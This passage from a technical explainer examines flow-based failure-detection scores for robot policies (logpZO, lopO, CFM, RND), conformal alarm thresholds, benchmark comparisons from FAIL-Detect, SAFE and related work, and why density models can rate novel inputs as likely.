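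Networks tend to fit smooth functions first, so the output at s = 0 is probably an average over nearby flow times. That average would give the new embedding a noticeable score. At s = 0.01, the squared estimate is 25.5 for the new embedding and 0.26 for an ordinary one that lies 0.01 from the surface. The one-step score may therefore contain information about distance from the surface, but only because the network fits the steep change badly.

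The one-step score also resembles random network distillation (RND), another method in FAIL-Detect. RND trains one network to copy the outputs of a second network, whose random weights stay fixed. The score is the squared copying error, which tends to be larger on unfamiliar inputs. One-step logpZO also uses the squared copying error as its score, but its network learns to copy −O. Xu and colleagues classify logpZO as density estimation and RND as a one-class discriminator, a method that doesn't model the data distribution. If the one-step version produced their results, the two methods belong in the same category.

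However, the function −O is much easier to copy than a random network, because a single linear layer can represent it exactly for every input. A network that learned this general rule would give zero to both successes and failures, so a better fit could make the monitor worse. With full inversion, a better fit should normally make the noise vectors more accurate. Engineers could test whether a better fit harms detection by training the same flow for longer, or by adding a direct connection from its input to its output. The ablations by Xu and colleagues vary the alarm threshold but not the flow's size, training time or number of steps.

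### The expected size of the score

The scores of successful rollouts would also show which version a monitor uses. If full inversion works as intended, z is d-dimensional standard Gaussian noise, so its squared length follows a chi-squared distribution with mean d and standard deviation √(2d). *Detecting Modeling Bias with Continuous Time Flow Models on Weak Lensing Maps* (2025) reports that astronomers widely use a chi-squared check to assess how well a model fits survey data.

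| Task | Dimensions d | Expected score of a success under full inversion | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 274 | 274 | 23 |
| Transport | 548 | 548 | 33 |
| Towel folding | 4,176 | 4,176 | 91 |
| Spill wiping | 6,732 | 6,732 | 116 |

The one-step version should give much smaller values, depending on how well the network has averaged out the noise in its targets. If it has effectively averaged 50 independent standard Gaussian noise vectors for each embedding, the average has an expected squared length of d/50, so a success in the Square task would score about 5.5. A poorly fitted network could score higher, so a value near d would not prove that the monitor uses full inversion. A value of 5 would rule out an accurate full inversion.

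Xu and colleagues plot their scores over time but do not tabulate them or compare them with d. Detection does not depend on the overall scale of the scores, because they set the alarm level from the scores of successful rollouts. But comparing the scores with d takes little effort, since a monitor already computes them during calibration.

The table also suggests that full inversion may be weaker in high dimensions. If an otherwise ordinary embedding is ten standard deviations out in one direction, that deviation adds about 100 to its score. This is more than four standard deviations of the scores for successes in the Square task, but less than one in the spill task, where the monitor would probably miss it. An ideal one-step score is zero for every success, so it has no such variation. A one-step score from a network whose error is small on familiar embeddings and large on unfamiliar ones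 could therefore detect this case more easily than full inversion, even though the score has no clear meaning as a density.

### How the number of steps changes the score

There are many approximations between one-step and exact inversion. The simplest solver, Euler's method, divides the interval into K equal steps and evaluates the network once at the start of each. The one-step formula in Appendix A is Euler's method with K = 1.

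The next table applies this method to the ideal velocity field, so all the errors come from the solver. The first two score columns use the Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. The last score column uses the thin direction from before, which has a standard deviation of 0.01. Its score is for a point ten standard deviations from the mean.

| Euler steps | Point 2.5 (1 standard deviation out) | Point 4 (4 standard deviations out) | Thin direction (10 standard deviations out) |
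|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 2.6 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 7.4 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 11.9 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.97 | 15.5 | 43 |
| Exact | 1 | 16 | 100 |

Within the first Gaussian, two steps are enough to restore the correct ratio of 16 between the points. The scores become inaccurate when directions have very different widths. For Gaussian data, exact inversion gives the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures the deviation in each direction in units of that direction's standard deviation. Euler's method with K steps stretches directions much thinner than 1/K by a factor of only about K − 1, so it understates deviations along them. With ten steps, the extreme deviation in the thin direction scores about the same as an ordinary deviation in the wide one.

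A monitor that uses few solver steps therefore mostly measures deviations along the wide directions, where successful embeddings already vary a lot. This would suppress false alarms from tiny changes in lighting, but it could also make the monitor miss a nut that has slipped by a few millimetres. A solver with an adaptive step size would take smaller steps near s = 0, where the thin directions change fastest, but it would need more network evaluations.

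Each Euler step needs one forward pass, and the passes must run one after another, so the running time is about proportional to the number of steps. Even 100 steps take much less computation than lopO with an exact divergence, which also needs many backward passes at every solver step. If the published 0.04 seconds is for a single evaluation, ten steps would take up to 0.4 seconds, still less than the 1.45 seconds for STAC, a competing monitor that samples 256 action predictions at each time step. The extra time for ten steps instead of one is probably manageable, so there is little reason to accept an ideal score of zero just to save time.

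### What the missing determinant would add

Full inversion still omits the volume term. This term is constant for Gaussian data, so full inversion and lopO rank all embeddings identically. For non-Gaussian data, the rankings can differ, sometimes greatly.

Suppose a robot has to pass a block, as in the T-pushing task. In successful runs it passes 10 cm to the left or right of the block's centre, equally often, with a standard deviation of 1 cm on each side. In one dimension, an exact flow preserves the order of the points, so each position maps to the noise value with the same percentile. The point halfway between the groups, 0 cm, is the median of the data, so it maps to the median of the Gaussian, z = 0.

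| Position | Negative log-likelihood (lopO) | Volume term | Full-inversion logpZO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm, middle of the right-hand group | 1.6 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 12 cm, edge of the right-hand group | 3.6 | −0.1 | 5.2 |
| 0 cm, straight at the block | 50.9 | −50.0 | 0 |

A robot heading straight at the block gets the lowest possible logpZO score. Its position is extremely improbable, but only the volume term reflects this. The flow has to be continuous and almost no data fall in the wide gap, so it squeezes the gap into a tiny interval around z = 0.

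This case is deliberately extreme. A real embedding has hundreds of other coordinates, and an impending collision would probably change some of them in ways that lengthen z. But demonstrations often fall into separate groups, such as an open or closed gripper, or a grasp from either side. A continuous, invertible flow also maps the empty regions between those groups into noise space, and parts of them can land near the centre of the Gaussian. Failures that mix two valid strategies are the most likely to produce embeddings in these regions.

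Dropping the determinant also lets the monitor avoid lopO's divergence estimates and its sensitivity to the thickness of the data surface. Unlike a density, an exact z stays the same when the units change. However, both one-step and full-inversion logpZO rate z = 0 as the most normal value, even though real noise in 274 dimensions almost never comes close to it.

### CFM and the curvature of the path

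FAIL-Detect includes another score based on a flow over embeddings, called CFM. It is named after consistency flow matching, which trains a flow to follow straight paths. The score measures the curvature of the path from an embedding towards noise, using the variance of the flow along that path. Xu and colleagues reason that training makes the paths of familiar embeddings straight, so a strongly curved path suggests an unfamiliar embedding. They train a separate network for this score, for 200 epochs in simulation compared with 500 for logpZO.

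Under ordinary flow matching, even common embeddings follow curved paths. In the Gaussian with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, the velocity on the ideal path from 2.5 starts at −2.5 and ends at −1. On the path from 4, the velocity starts at −4 and ends at +2, so the point moves down, turns around and returns to 4. The variance of the velocity over the path is 0.21 for the first point and 3.43 for the second. The ratio is again 16, so in this example curvature ranks points exactly as full inversion does. Both scores use the same network evaluations, so a monitor that performs full inversion could also compute curvature with almost no extra computation.

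Consistency training tries to remove the curvature of the flow's paths. If it succeeded perfectly, every familiar embedding would have a CFM score of zero, and an unfamiliar one would stand out only where the straightness failed to generalise. CFM would then depend on the network's errors, much as one-step logpZO does. A perfectly straight flow would also justify the single step, because the velocity would stay constant along each path and O + f(O, 0) would give the same z as full inversion. However, Xu and colleagues apply the one-step formula to the flow trained by plain regression, where the velocity is not constant.

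Rao and colleagues prove that if a policy has only one possible action for an observation, every path from noise to that action is straight and has constant speed. This does not justify the single step there, because the result concerns paths that start from noise. In reverse, all those paths start from the same point and spread out to every possible noise vector, so the velocity at that point cannot identify any one of them. Their average leads to zero, as before.

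Rao and colleagues score the policy's own action flow by its curvature. Their score adds up the changes in velocity over the steps that turn noise into an action, then divides the total by the average speed. The policy computes these velocities anyway, so the score needs no second network or extra evaluations. They show that the path bends only when the predicted action changes along the way, and that when the possible actions are close together, the average score grows in proportion to their variance.

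To check this, they sampled several action chunks for the same observation and measured how much the chunks differed. Across four vision-language-action models and three benchmarks, the rank correlation between curvature and this difference ranged from 0.38 to 0.83. Curvature is therefore a useful but uneven substitute for repeated sampling. It can also be high when nothing is wrong. For example, when π0.5 was about to grasp the mug, its flow paths curved because closing the gripper immediately and waiting a moment were both reasonable actions.

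## Alarm thresholds and measured detection performance

A monitor based on a score such as logpZO needs a threshold that triggers an alarm. FAIL-Detect sets a separate threshold for each time step with conformal prediction, a method that uses past successes to limit the rate of false alarms. This limit holds even for a score that cannot detect failures, so only experiments can show whether a score catches them. In FAIL-Detect's experiments, logpZO did best overall, but in later tests on larger policies it did about as well as a Gaussian fitted to the same features.

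### Building the band

Scores rise and fall even when a task goes well. Closing the gripper on a nut may produce a higher score than carrying it through empty space, in every successful run. A constant threshold high enough to tolerate the grasp could miss a smaller but abnormal rise later on. Xu and colleagues therefore compute a threshold curve from successful rollouts of the policy:

1. Split the successful rollouts into two groups, A and B.
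2. Average the scores of group A at each time step t. This gives the mean curve μ_t.
3. For each rollout in group B, find the largest amount by which its score exceeds the mean curve at any step, measured in units of a width function w(t).
4. Take the (1 − α)-quantile of these largest deviations and call it h. With α = 0.05, the value in all the main experiments, about 95% of the rollouts in group B stay within h.
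5. In later rollouts, raise an alarm when the score at step t is above μ_t + h·w(t).

The function w(t) can be constant, which gives a band of equal width throughout the task, or adaptive. The adaptive version is the largest distance between group A's scores and their mean at each step, after excluding the most extreme rollouts, so the band is wider where successful runs vary a lot. The towel-folding experiments use the constant version, and the spill experiments with a diffusion policy use the adaptive one.

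Step 3 subtracts the mean from the score. The formula in the paper's appendix does the reverse, so it measures how far a successful rollout falls below the mean curve, which is the wrong quantity for an upper limit. In the invented example below, the mean curve is 10, 12, 20, 12 and w(t) is 1.

| Invented rollout in group B | Scores at steps 1 to 4 | Largest rise above the mean | Largest fall below the mean |
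|---|---|---|---|
| J | 11, 12, 23, 11 | 3 | 1 |
| K | 9, 14, 18, 12 | 2 | 2 |
| L | 10, 11, 26, 13 | 6 | 1 |
| M | 8, 12, 21, 16 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose h is the largest of the four deviations. Using the rises gives h = 6 and a threshold curve of 16, 18, 26, 18, which none of the four successful rollouts crosses. Using the falls gives h = 2 and a curve of 12, 14, 22, 14, which flags three of the four successful rollouts used to compute it.

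The sign matters mainly when scores vary asymmetrically around their mean. Squared errors and squared lengths will often rise further above their mean than they fall below it, because they cannot be negative but have no upper limit. The printed formula would then make the band too narrow. It may be a misprint, and the released code would show which sign the experiments used.

### What the guarantee covers

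The band applies to whole rollouts, so step 3 takes the largest deviation over all time steps. A separate false-alarm limit for each time step would be much weaker. If each of 100 time steps had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, 99.4% of successful rollouts would trigger at least one.

The guarantee assumes that the new successful rollout is exchangeable with those in group B, meaning that all of them come from the same process and their order carries no information. If group B has n rollouts, the new one is as likely as any other to have the largest deviation of the n + 1. When h equals the largest deviation in group B, the chance that the new rollout's deviation exceeds h is therefore at most 1/(n + 1). Limiting false alarms to 5% in this way requires at least 19 rollouts in group B.

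Some of the hardware bands use fewer rollouts. To calibrate the band for a crumpled towel, Xu and colleagues used four successful rollouts for the mean curve and 13 for the width. Even with h set to the largest deviation, 13 rollouts can only guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 7.1%. The band for a flat towel uses 23 rollouts for its width, which lowers this bound to 4.2%.

These rates are also averages over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected, so a particular band can be worse. A band calibrated on 23 rollouts has a 9% chance of flagging more than a tenth of later successes. With 13 rollouts, the chance is 25%.

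Published results for random network distillation (RND) on the simulated Can task suggest that the false alarm rate can exceed its nominal limit α by a wide margin. Xu and colleagues report a weighted accuracy of 0.99 at α = 0.137. Because about 98% of the rollouts succeed, this accuracy is 0.98 times the detection rate plus 0.02 times the true negative rate. Missing even one of the roughly 20 failures would have lowered it to about 0.95, so the monitor must have detected them all. The true negative rate must then have been below about 0.75, or 0.80 if the success rate was 97.5%. In either case, the monitor flagged at least a fifth of the successful rollouts, compared with the nominal 13.7%. A reversed sign could cause this, but so could a small or unlucky calibration set.

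The guarantee does not cover missed failures. Random scores would satisfy it, flagging about 5% of successes and about 5% of failures of the same length. At α = 0.05, far fewer than 95% of alarms may be correct if failures are rare. In 1,000 rollouts of the Can task with 20 failures, a 5% false alarm rate produces 49 false alarms, so even if the monitor catches every failure, only 29% of its alarms are correct.

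Whether the threshold should vary over time depends on the task. The band compares a rollout with others at the same time step, so a robot that grasps the nut 30 steps late is compared with robots that are already carrying it. Seligmann and colleagues use a constant threshold because the episodes in one of their tasks, Drawer, vary greatly in length.

FAIL-Detect tests the effect of the threshold directly by giving STAC, a monitor that compares batches of sampled actions, a time-varying band in place of its usual constant threshold. On the Square task, this cut STAC's average detection time from 352 steps to 119. Successful rollouts take about 151 steps, so the original alarms came long after a working robot would have finished. Detection became faster in all eight simulated settings, while weighted accuracy rose in five and fell in three. The largest drop was from 0.72 to 0.46, in Transport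 with a moved camera. Part of FAIL-Detect's advantage over STAC therefore comes from the threshold rather than the learned score.

No single value of α was best in every setting. Raising it from 0.01 to 0.20 increased RND's weighted accuracy from 0.62 to 0.76 on Square under familiar conditions, but lowered it from 0.90 to 0.79 on Transport with the moved camera. Xu and colleagues recommend choosing α according to how serious a false alarm would be.

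### FAIL-Detect's experiments

The simulated tests use the Square, Transport, Can, and Toolhang tasks from the Robomimic benchmark. In Toolhang, an arm assembles a frame from several parts. Xu and colleagues create unfamiliar conditions by raising one camera by 10 cm during the rollout, as if someone had bumped it, just after step 50, or step 15 in the shorter Can task. The change lowered the flow-matching policy's success rate from 85% to 63% on Transport, from 98% to 84% on Can, and from 77% to 53% on Toolhang.

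For flow-matching policies, each task has 1,000 test rollouts under familiar conditions and 2,000 with the moved camera. Diffusion policies generate actions more slowly, so their tasks have 125 and 250 rollouts, respectively.

The hardware tests use two Franka arms. In one version of the towel task, a person pulls the towel out of position after the first fold. In another, the towel starts crumpled next to a blue spatula that never appeared in training. The spill task uses the unfamiliar green towel.

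Each hardware test has only 20 or 50 rollouts, and some contain very few failures. For example, towel folding under familiar conditions produced only two failures, and Xu and colleagues put both in a test set of 20 rollouts. The detection rate in that test can only be 0, 50 or 100%. Detecting one more failure raises the balanced accuracy by 25 percentage points, so differences of a few points between scores mean little there.

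### How the scores ranked

The main simulated comparison covers eight settings (four tasks, each with and without the camera move) and two accuracy measures, which makes 16 cases. The hardware comparison has 12. The table shows how often each score ranked in the top three and how often it ranked first.

| Score | Top three, simulation (of 16) | First, simulation | Top three, hardware (of 12) | First, hardware |
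|---|---|---|---|---|
| logpZO | 12 | 9 or 10 | 10 | 5 |
| RND | 12 | 4 | 8 | not stated |
| SPARC (smoothness of the actions) | 7 | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| STAC | 6 | 3 | not tested | not tested |
| PCA-kmeans | 3 | 0 | 9 | 2 |
| CFM (curvature of the flow path) | not stated | not stated | 9 | 3 |

logpZO has ten wins in simulation according to the paper's text, but nine according to a figure caption in one version. RND has four wins and STAC has three, so nine for logpZO would bring the total to exactly 16, the number of cases, while ten would require a tie.

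Xu and colleagues show lopO's results only in charts and don't count how often it ranked in the top three, but their counts for other scores limit how often it could have. In simulation, five other scores take 40 of the 48 top-three places, which leaves eight for lopO, CFM, NatPN and DER, another learned score that predicts its own uncertainty about the actions. On hardware, four other scores take all 36 places, so lopO never reached the top three there unless some scores tied. A noisy divergence estimate or a poorly learned density could explain lopO's low ranking.

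logpZO's lead over RND depends partly on the metric. According to Xu and colleagues, logpZO does especially well on weighted accuracy, while RND better balances the detection rate and the true negative rate. Under their formula, a monitor that flags every rollout of Can would get a weighted accuracy of 0.98. A score that raises alarms too readily therefore benefits from this metric whenever the policy is good, and half of the 16 cases use weighted accuracy.

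On hardware, logpZO barely beat PCA-kmeans, placing in the top three ten times to its nine. PCA-kmeans trains no network of its own. It compresses the demonstration embeddings with principal component analysis, groups them into 64 clusters, and scores a new embedding by its distance to the nearest cluster centre. The much larger gap in simulation shows that PCA-kmeans is not reliable, but the hardware results are only weak evidence that a robot needs a learned flow.

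In seven of the eight simulated settings, logpZO was among the three fastest methods to detect failures, and it was the fastest in three. RND was among the three fastest in only three settings, but it still raised alarms before the average successful run would have finished. Computing logpZO was also 36 to 44 times faster than computing STAC, which was too slow for the hardware tests.

Balanced accuracy averages about 76% in simulation (75% in one version of the paper) and about 74% on hardware when each setting uses its best FAIL-Detect score. These averages are optimistic because the best score is chosen after seeing the results. An engineer has to choose one score before deployment and should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

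Xu and colleagues also found that the learned scores sometimes depend more on simple robot readings, such as whether the gripper is open or closed, than on image features. This may explain some of their clearest successes. When a nut slips out, the fingers close further, so logpZO could rise sharply without using the images. A nut that lands on the rod at a slight tilt doesn't change the gripper reading in this way. Xu and colleagues suggest adding longer histories, sound and touch.

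### When conditions change after calibration

In simulation, a band calibrated under familiar conditions also worked well after the camera moved, but on hardware it often failed. When the towel was crumpled or green, most scores did worse with the original band, and in some cases the monitor flagged every successful rollout as a failure. The true negative rate was then zero, so balanced accuracy could not exceed 50%.

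The guarantee does not rule this out, since successes with a crumpled towel are not exchangeable with successes with a flat one. Xu and colleagues also note that successes under the new conditions were often slow or jerky, and suggest that some should perhaps count as failures. That is reasonable if smooth motion is part of the task. But 29 of the 50 rollouts with the crumpled towel ended with a correctly folded towel, and an operator who stopped them all would lose those 29 successes.

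Calibrating a separate band for each setting reduces the problem, but somebody has to notice the change and collect new successes first, and the crumpled-towel band needed 17 of them. A monitor is most useful when conditions change without warning, and then only the old band is available.

*SAFE* (2025) reports the same weakness on a larger scale. When bands calibrated on one set of tasks were applied to unseen tasks, the false alarm rate of SAFE's own detectors exceeded α on three of five benchmarks, and every other method's rate exceeded it on at least one.

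### logpZO with failure data

*SAFE*, which shares two authors with FAIL-Detect, tests logpZO on three vision-language-action models: OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST. One detector has to cover many tasks, including some absent from its training data, instead of each task having its own detector. On LIBERO-10, a simulated benchmark of ten long tasks, three randomly chosen tasks are unseen. The real-robot test has 13 tasks, three of them unseen, with 30 successes and 30 failures per task.

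The SAFE researchers train one flow on embeddings from successful rollouts and another on embeddings from failed ones. The score is the difference between the two:

score = logpZO_success − logpZO_failure.

The difference is high when an embedding looks unlike the successes and like the failures. If both terms were exact negative log-likelihoods, it would equal the logarithm of the failure density divided by the success density, which is the best possible statistic for telling the two groups apart from a single embedding. logpZO omits the volume terms, so the difference only approximates this log ratio. The test measures how the flow performs when failure data are available, and detecting failures with such data is easier than the problem FAIL-Detect set out to solve.

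The next table gives the area under the ROC curve in percent. The distance methods also use both successes and failures, subtracting the distance to one group from the distance to the other. SAFE's own detector is a small network trained to separate the two groups.

| Score | Seen tasks, simulation | Unseen tasks, simulation | Seen tasks, real robot | Unseen tasks, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
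| SAFE (small feedforward network) | 81.4 | 78.0 | 86.8 | 64.2 |
| Cosine distance to nearest neighbours | 81.3 | 73.9 | 80.2 | 59.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80.3 | 67.5 | 75.5 | 53.9 |
| logpZO | 79.7 | 71.0 | 64.4 | 52.2 |
| RND | 74.6 | 66.0 | 62.0 | 45.8 |

logpZO beats RND in every column, which supports FAIL-Detect's ranking of the two. Against the Mahalanobis distance the result is mixed. The flow's lead of 3.5 points on unseen simulated tasks comes from a single benchmark, SimplerEnv, where it scored 74.7 and the Mahalanobis distance scored 52.8. The latter figure has a standard deviation of 32 over three random splits of the tasks. On the other three simulated benchmarks, the Mahalanobis distance led by between 0.7 and 5.9 points.

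The comparison slightly favours the distance methods, because SAFE also tried summing their scores over time and kept whichever version worked better on seen tasks. It ran logpZO and RND without accumulation, as in FAIL-Detect's published code. This difference may account for part of logpZO's 11-point deficit to the Mahalanobis distance on seen real-robot tasks, but nobody has tested logpZO with accumulation.

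All the methods did poorly on unseen real-robot tasks, where logpZO was close to chance. *SAFE* concludes that logpZO and RND overfit to the training tasks. A new task produces new embeddings even when the robot performs it well, so a novelty score partly measures whether the task is new.

SAFE also removes a flaw that can inflate results on such benchmarks. The LIBERO simulator stops a rollout as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failing one run to the time limit, so a detector that only counted elapsed time would separate the two perfectly. SAFE therefore cuts all rollouts of a task to the length of the shortest one before computing the area. STAC's average detection time of 352 steps on Square shows why this matters, since a timer that raised an alarm at step 300 would have been faster.

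### Flow or Gaussian

Seligmann and colleagues make the most direct comparison between a flow and a Gaussian, using only successful demonstrations. They take features from the last layer of π0.5 and X-VLA, with one feature vector for each action in the chunk. These vectors normally depend on the random noise from which the policy generates the actions, so Seligmann and colleagues use the same noise vector every time. The features then change only when the observation changes.

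Three scores use these features. The Mahalanobis score fits a separate Gaussian to each position in the chunk and takes the largest squared distance. The RND score averages the copying error over the positions, and logpZO uses a flow trained on all the positions together. The six real-world tasks have roughly 80 rollouts each.

The main metric is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the detection rate. Random scores give an area close to the share of failures, so these values are not comparable with areas under the ROC curve. Another metric, for which lower is better, combines precision with detection time and counts a missed failure as one detected at the end.

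| | logpZO | RND | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, mean precision-recall area | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| X-VLA, mean precision-recall area | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| π0.5, mean detection-time area | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| X-VLA, mean detection-time area | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Preparation time in minutes | 183 | 153 | 70 |

The three methods are practically tied. On π0.5, the flow (logpZO) leads the Gaussian by 0.04, a small margin compared with its variation between tasks and training runs. The flow was well ahead on the Blocks task (0.88 to 0.73) but well behind on Mixer (0.61 to 0.77). Seligmann and colleagues trained logpZO and RND only once for most tasks. On Kitchen with π0.5, where they trained the flow three times, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.32 to 1.00.

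The Gaussian is much faster to prepare. Most of its 70 minutes go into running the policy over the demonstrations to collect features, which every method requires. Computing the means and covariances takes only about three minutes, while the flow adds nearly two hours.

Other choices made more difference than the type of score. The mean precision-recall area for X-VLA was 0.74 with a single Gaussian for all positions in the chunk and 0.91 with separate Gaussians. Fixing the noise vector had an even larger effect on RND. RND's area on π0.5 was 0.73 with the fixed noise and 0.49 with features from random noise and all steps of the action flow. For an engineer with limited time, improving the features is probably a better first step than replacing the Gaussian with a flow.

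Full inversion matches the squared Mahalanobis distance when features are Gaussian, so a flow can improve on that distance only when they are not. Features are probably not Gaussian when demonstrators solve a task in several ways, since they then form separate groups, and a single Gaussian also covers the empty space between them. But logpZO leaves out the volume term, which was the only warning in the example of the robot heading straight at a block. A tie between logpZO and the Gaussian could therefore mean that the features are close to Gaussian, or that the flow's advantage lies in the omitted volume term. Running lopO on the same features would help distinguish these explanations, but neither *SAFE* nor Seligmann and colleagues include it.

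The flow model logpZO may have a real advantage on Cups, a task Seligmann and colleagues chose because its demonstrations include several valid strategies. On X-VLA, its precision-recall area was 0.95, compared with 0.78 for the Gaussian. On π0.5 the lead was only 0.61 to 0.58, and both logpZO figures come from a single training run.

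## Why density models can rate novel images as likely

Density models often rate novel images as more likely than images like their training data. Researchers disagree about the cause, and their explanations lead to different predictions about what happens when the input is a policy's features instead of pixels.

### The house-number result

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) reported this problem in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, the coupling-layer flow described earlier, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They then computed the likelihood of new CIFAR-10 photographs and of images from SVHN, a set of house numbers. They repeated the test with a Glow trained on images of clothing (FashionMNIST), using handwritten digits (MNIST) as the novel images. The table gives their results in bits per dimension, which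 is the negative log-likelihood in base 2 divided by the number of pixel values. A lower figure means a more likely image.

| Glow trained on | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the gap of 1.075 bits per value makes the average house number's log-likelihood about 2,290 nats (units of natural logarithm) higher. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (Kim, Phee and Yoon, 2026) cites an AUROC of 6.4% for Glow on this pair, which means the house number gets the higher likelihood in about 94% of random pairings with a photograph.

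Two other kinds of density model, PixelCNN and the variational autoencoder, also rated house numbers as more likely than the photographs they were trained on. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows made almost no difference, and stopping training early would not help either, because the gap was present throughout. A Glow trained on house numbers, however, does not rate the photographs as more likely. The CIFAR-10 model assigned the highest likelihood to images of a single constant colour, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

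logpZO drops the volume term, but this does not reliably fix the problem. In ordinary Glow, the house numbers had slightly longer noise vectors than the photographs, so the length of z alone would have correctly rated them as less likely by a small margin. The volume term outweighed that margin. Nalisnick and colleagues also trained a Glow whose volume term is the same for every image, so its likelihood depends only on the length of z. This model still rated the house numbers as more likely than the photographs.

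The result itself is no longer in dispute. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calls it the likelihood paradox and lists five kinds of correction it prompted. *The Signal in the Noise* (2026) also treats likelihood as an unreliable sign of novelty, but reports several competing explanations.

### Less variation around the same average

Nalisnick and colleagues suggest that house numbers are likely because they vary less than the photographs around nearly the same average image. Let P be the distribution of the training data, Q the distribution of the new data, and p the learned density. If P and Q have the same mean, a second-order expansion of log p around that mean gives

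E_Q[log p(x)] − E_P[log p(x)] ≈ ½ tr(C(Σ_Q − Σ_P)).

C is the matrix of second derivatives of log p at the mean, and Σ_P and Σ_Q are the covariances of the two distributions. A density usually peaks near the mean of its data, which makes C negative, so the difference is positive when Q varies less than P.

In the gripper example, log p has a second derivative of −¼. Suppose a faulty gripper closes at heights with the usual mean of 10 cm, but with a standard deviation of 1 cm instead of 2 cm. The average log p of its heights is then higher than that of the training data by ½ × (−¼) × (1 − 4) = 0.375 nats.

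In the version of Glow with a constant volume term, the relevant second derivatives are negative whatever the network's weights, so the sign of the predicted likelihood difference depends only on the variances. These were 11 to 21% smaller for house numbers across the three colour channels. This would explain why neither more training nor an ensemble helped. If the theory is right, moving every pixel towards mid-grey should also raise the likelihood, and it did for both sets of images. However, the expansion is accurate only near the mean, and the calculation does not cover flows with a varying volume term, such as ordinary Glow.

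For a policy, the relevant mean is the average embedding of successful runs. Dimming the lights brings pixel values closer together, but it doesn't necessarily bring the embedding closer to that mean. The image network turns a completely black image into an embedding that could be near the mean or far from it. Under the variance argument, we should expect a missed alarm only if it is near. An engineer could check this by covering the lens and scoring the resulting embedding.

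### The typical set

The gain of 0.375 nats is trivial for one number, but it becomes large when added up over hundreds. Standard Gaussian noise in 274 dimensions, the size of the Square embedding, has a squared length of about 274, with a standard deviation of 23. Nearly all samples therefore lie in a thin shell with a radius of about 16.6, although the density is highest at the origin.

This shell is the Gaussian's typical set, the region that contains nearly all samples. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, define it through the entropy H, which is the average of −log p(x). A single input x belongs to the typical set if

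|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε

for some chosen margin ε. For a standard Gaussian this becomes ½|d − ‖z‖²| ≤ ε, which excludes vectors that are too short as well as those that are too long.

The next table compares this rule with a one-sided alarm on squared length. The alarm triggers above 314, which 5% of ordinary samples exceed. ε is 23 nats, about two standard deviations of the log-density.

| Noise vector in 274 dimensions | Squared length | Log-density compared with an ordinary sample | Alarm above 314 | In the typical set |
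|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sample | 274 | 0 | no | yes |
| 10% more spread than usual | 332 | −29 | yes | no |
| Half the usual spread | 68.5 | +103 | no | no |
| All zeros | 0 | +137 | no | no |
| One coordinate at 16.6, the rest zero | 274 | 0 | no | yes |

An input with half the usual spread is 103 nats denser than an ordinary sample, yet nearly nine standard deviations shorter than expected. It will never trigger the one-sided alarm. Such vectors almost never occur because they occupy so little volume. Halving the radius of a 274-dimensional shell divides its volume by 2²⁷⁴, or about 10⁸², while the density rises by a factor of only about 10⁴⁵. The last row shows a limit of the typical set, which includes a vector that looks nothing like noise.

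According to the 2019 paper, image models behave similarly. An all-black image had the highest density of any input tested on a FashionMNIST model, but the model never generated one. Models trained on CIFAR-10 never generated house numbers either.

The same gap appears when comparing whole distributions. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, split the average likelihood into an entropy term and a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how badly one distribution describes samples from another. For a perfect model of P, samples from Q have the higher average log-likelihood exactly when

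H(P) − H(Q) > KL(Q‖P).

In the Gaussian example, halving the spread lowers the entropy by 274 × ln 2, or 190 nats. Subtracting the KL divergence of 87 nats leaves the same advantage of 103 nats. Even a perfect density model would therefore assign a higher likelihood to these novel inputs.

When each dimension contributes independently, as here, this advantage grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, and would reach about 2,500 nats with the 6,732 dimensions of the spill task. Kim and colleagues tested the effect of dimension by reducing images to a smaller number of nearly independent components. For a flow trained on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs, the AUROC against house numbers rose from 0.08 with 1,024 components to 0.35 with 30, which is still worse than chance.

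The typical-set argument predicts that a robot's failure monitor can miss a failure when part of the embedding maps to noise coordinates unusually close to zero. Suppose an arm blocks one camera and 64 of the 274 noise coordinates drop to nearly zero. The squared length falls from 274 to about 210. If the nut then slips and adds 60 through the other coordinates, the total returns to about 270, and the monitor does not detect the failure. If the blocked camera instead pushes those 64 coordinates far from zero, the score rises and the monitor works as intended.

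### Is the learned density wrong?

The Gaussian example shows that a perfect model can prefer novel inputs, but it does not show that this happened with the house numbers. In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) dispute the typical-set explanation and attribute the failures to misestimation, a difference between the learned density and the true one. Le Lan and Dinh (discussed below) argue that this conclusion assumes that the two kinds of image never overlap. If they never do, the true density of photographs is zero at every house number, KL(Q‖P) is infinite, and the inequality above cannot hold.

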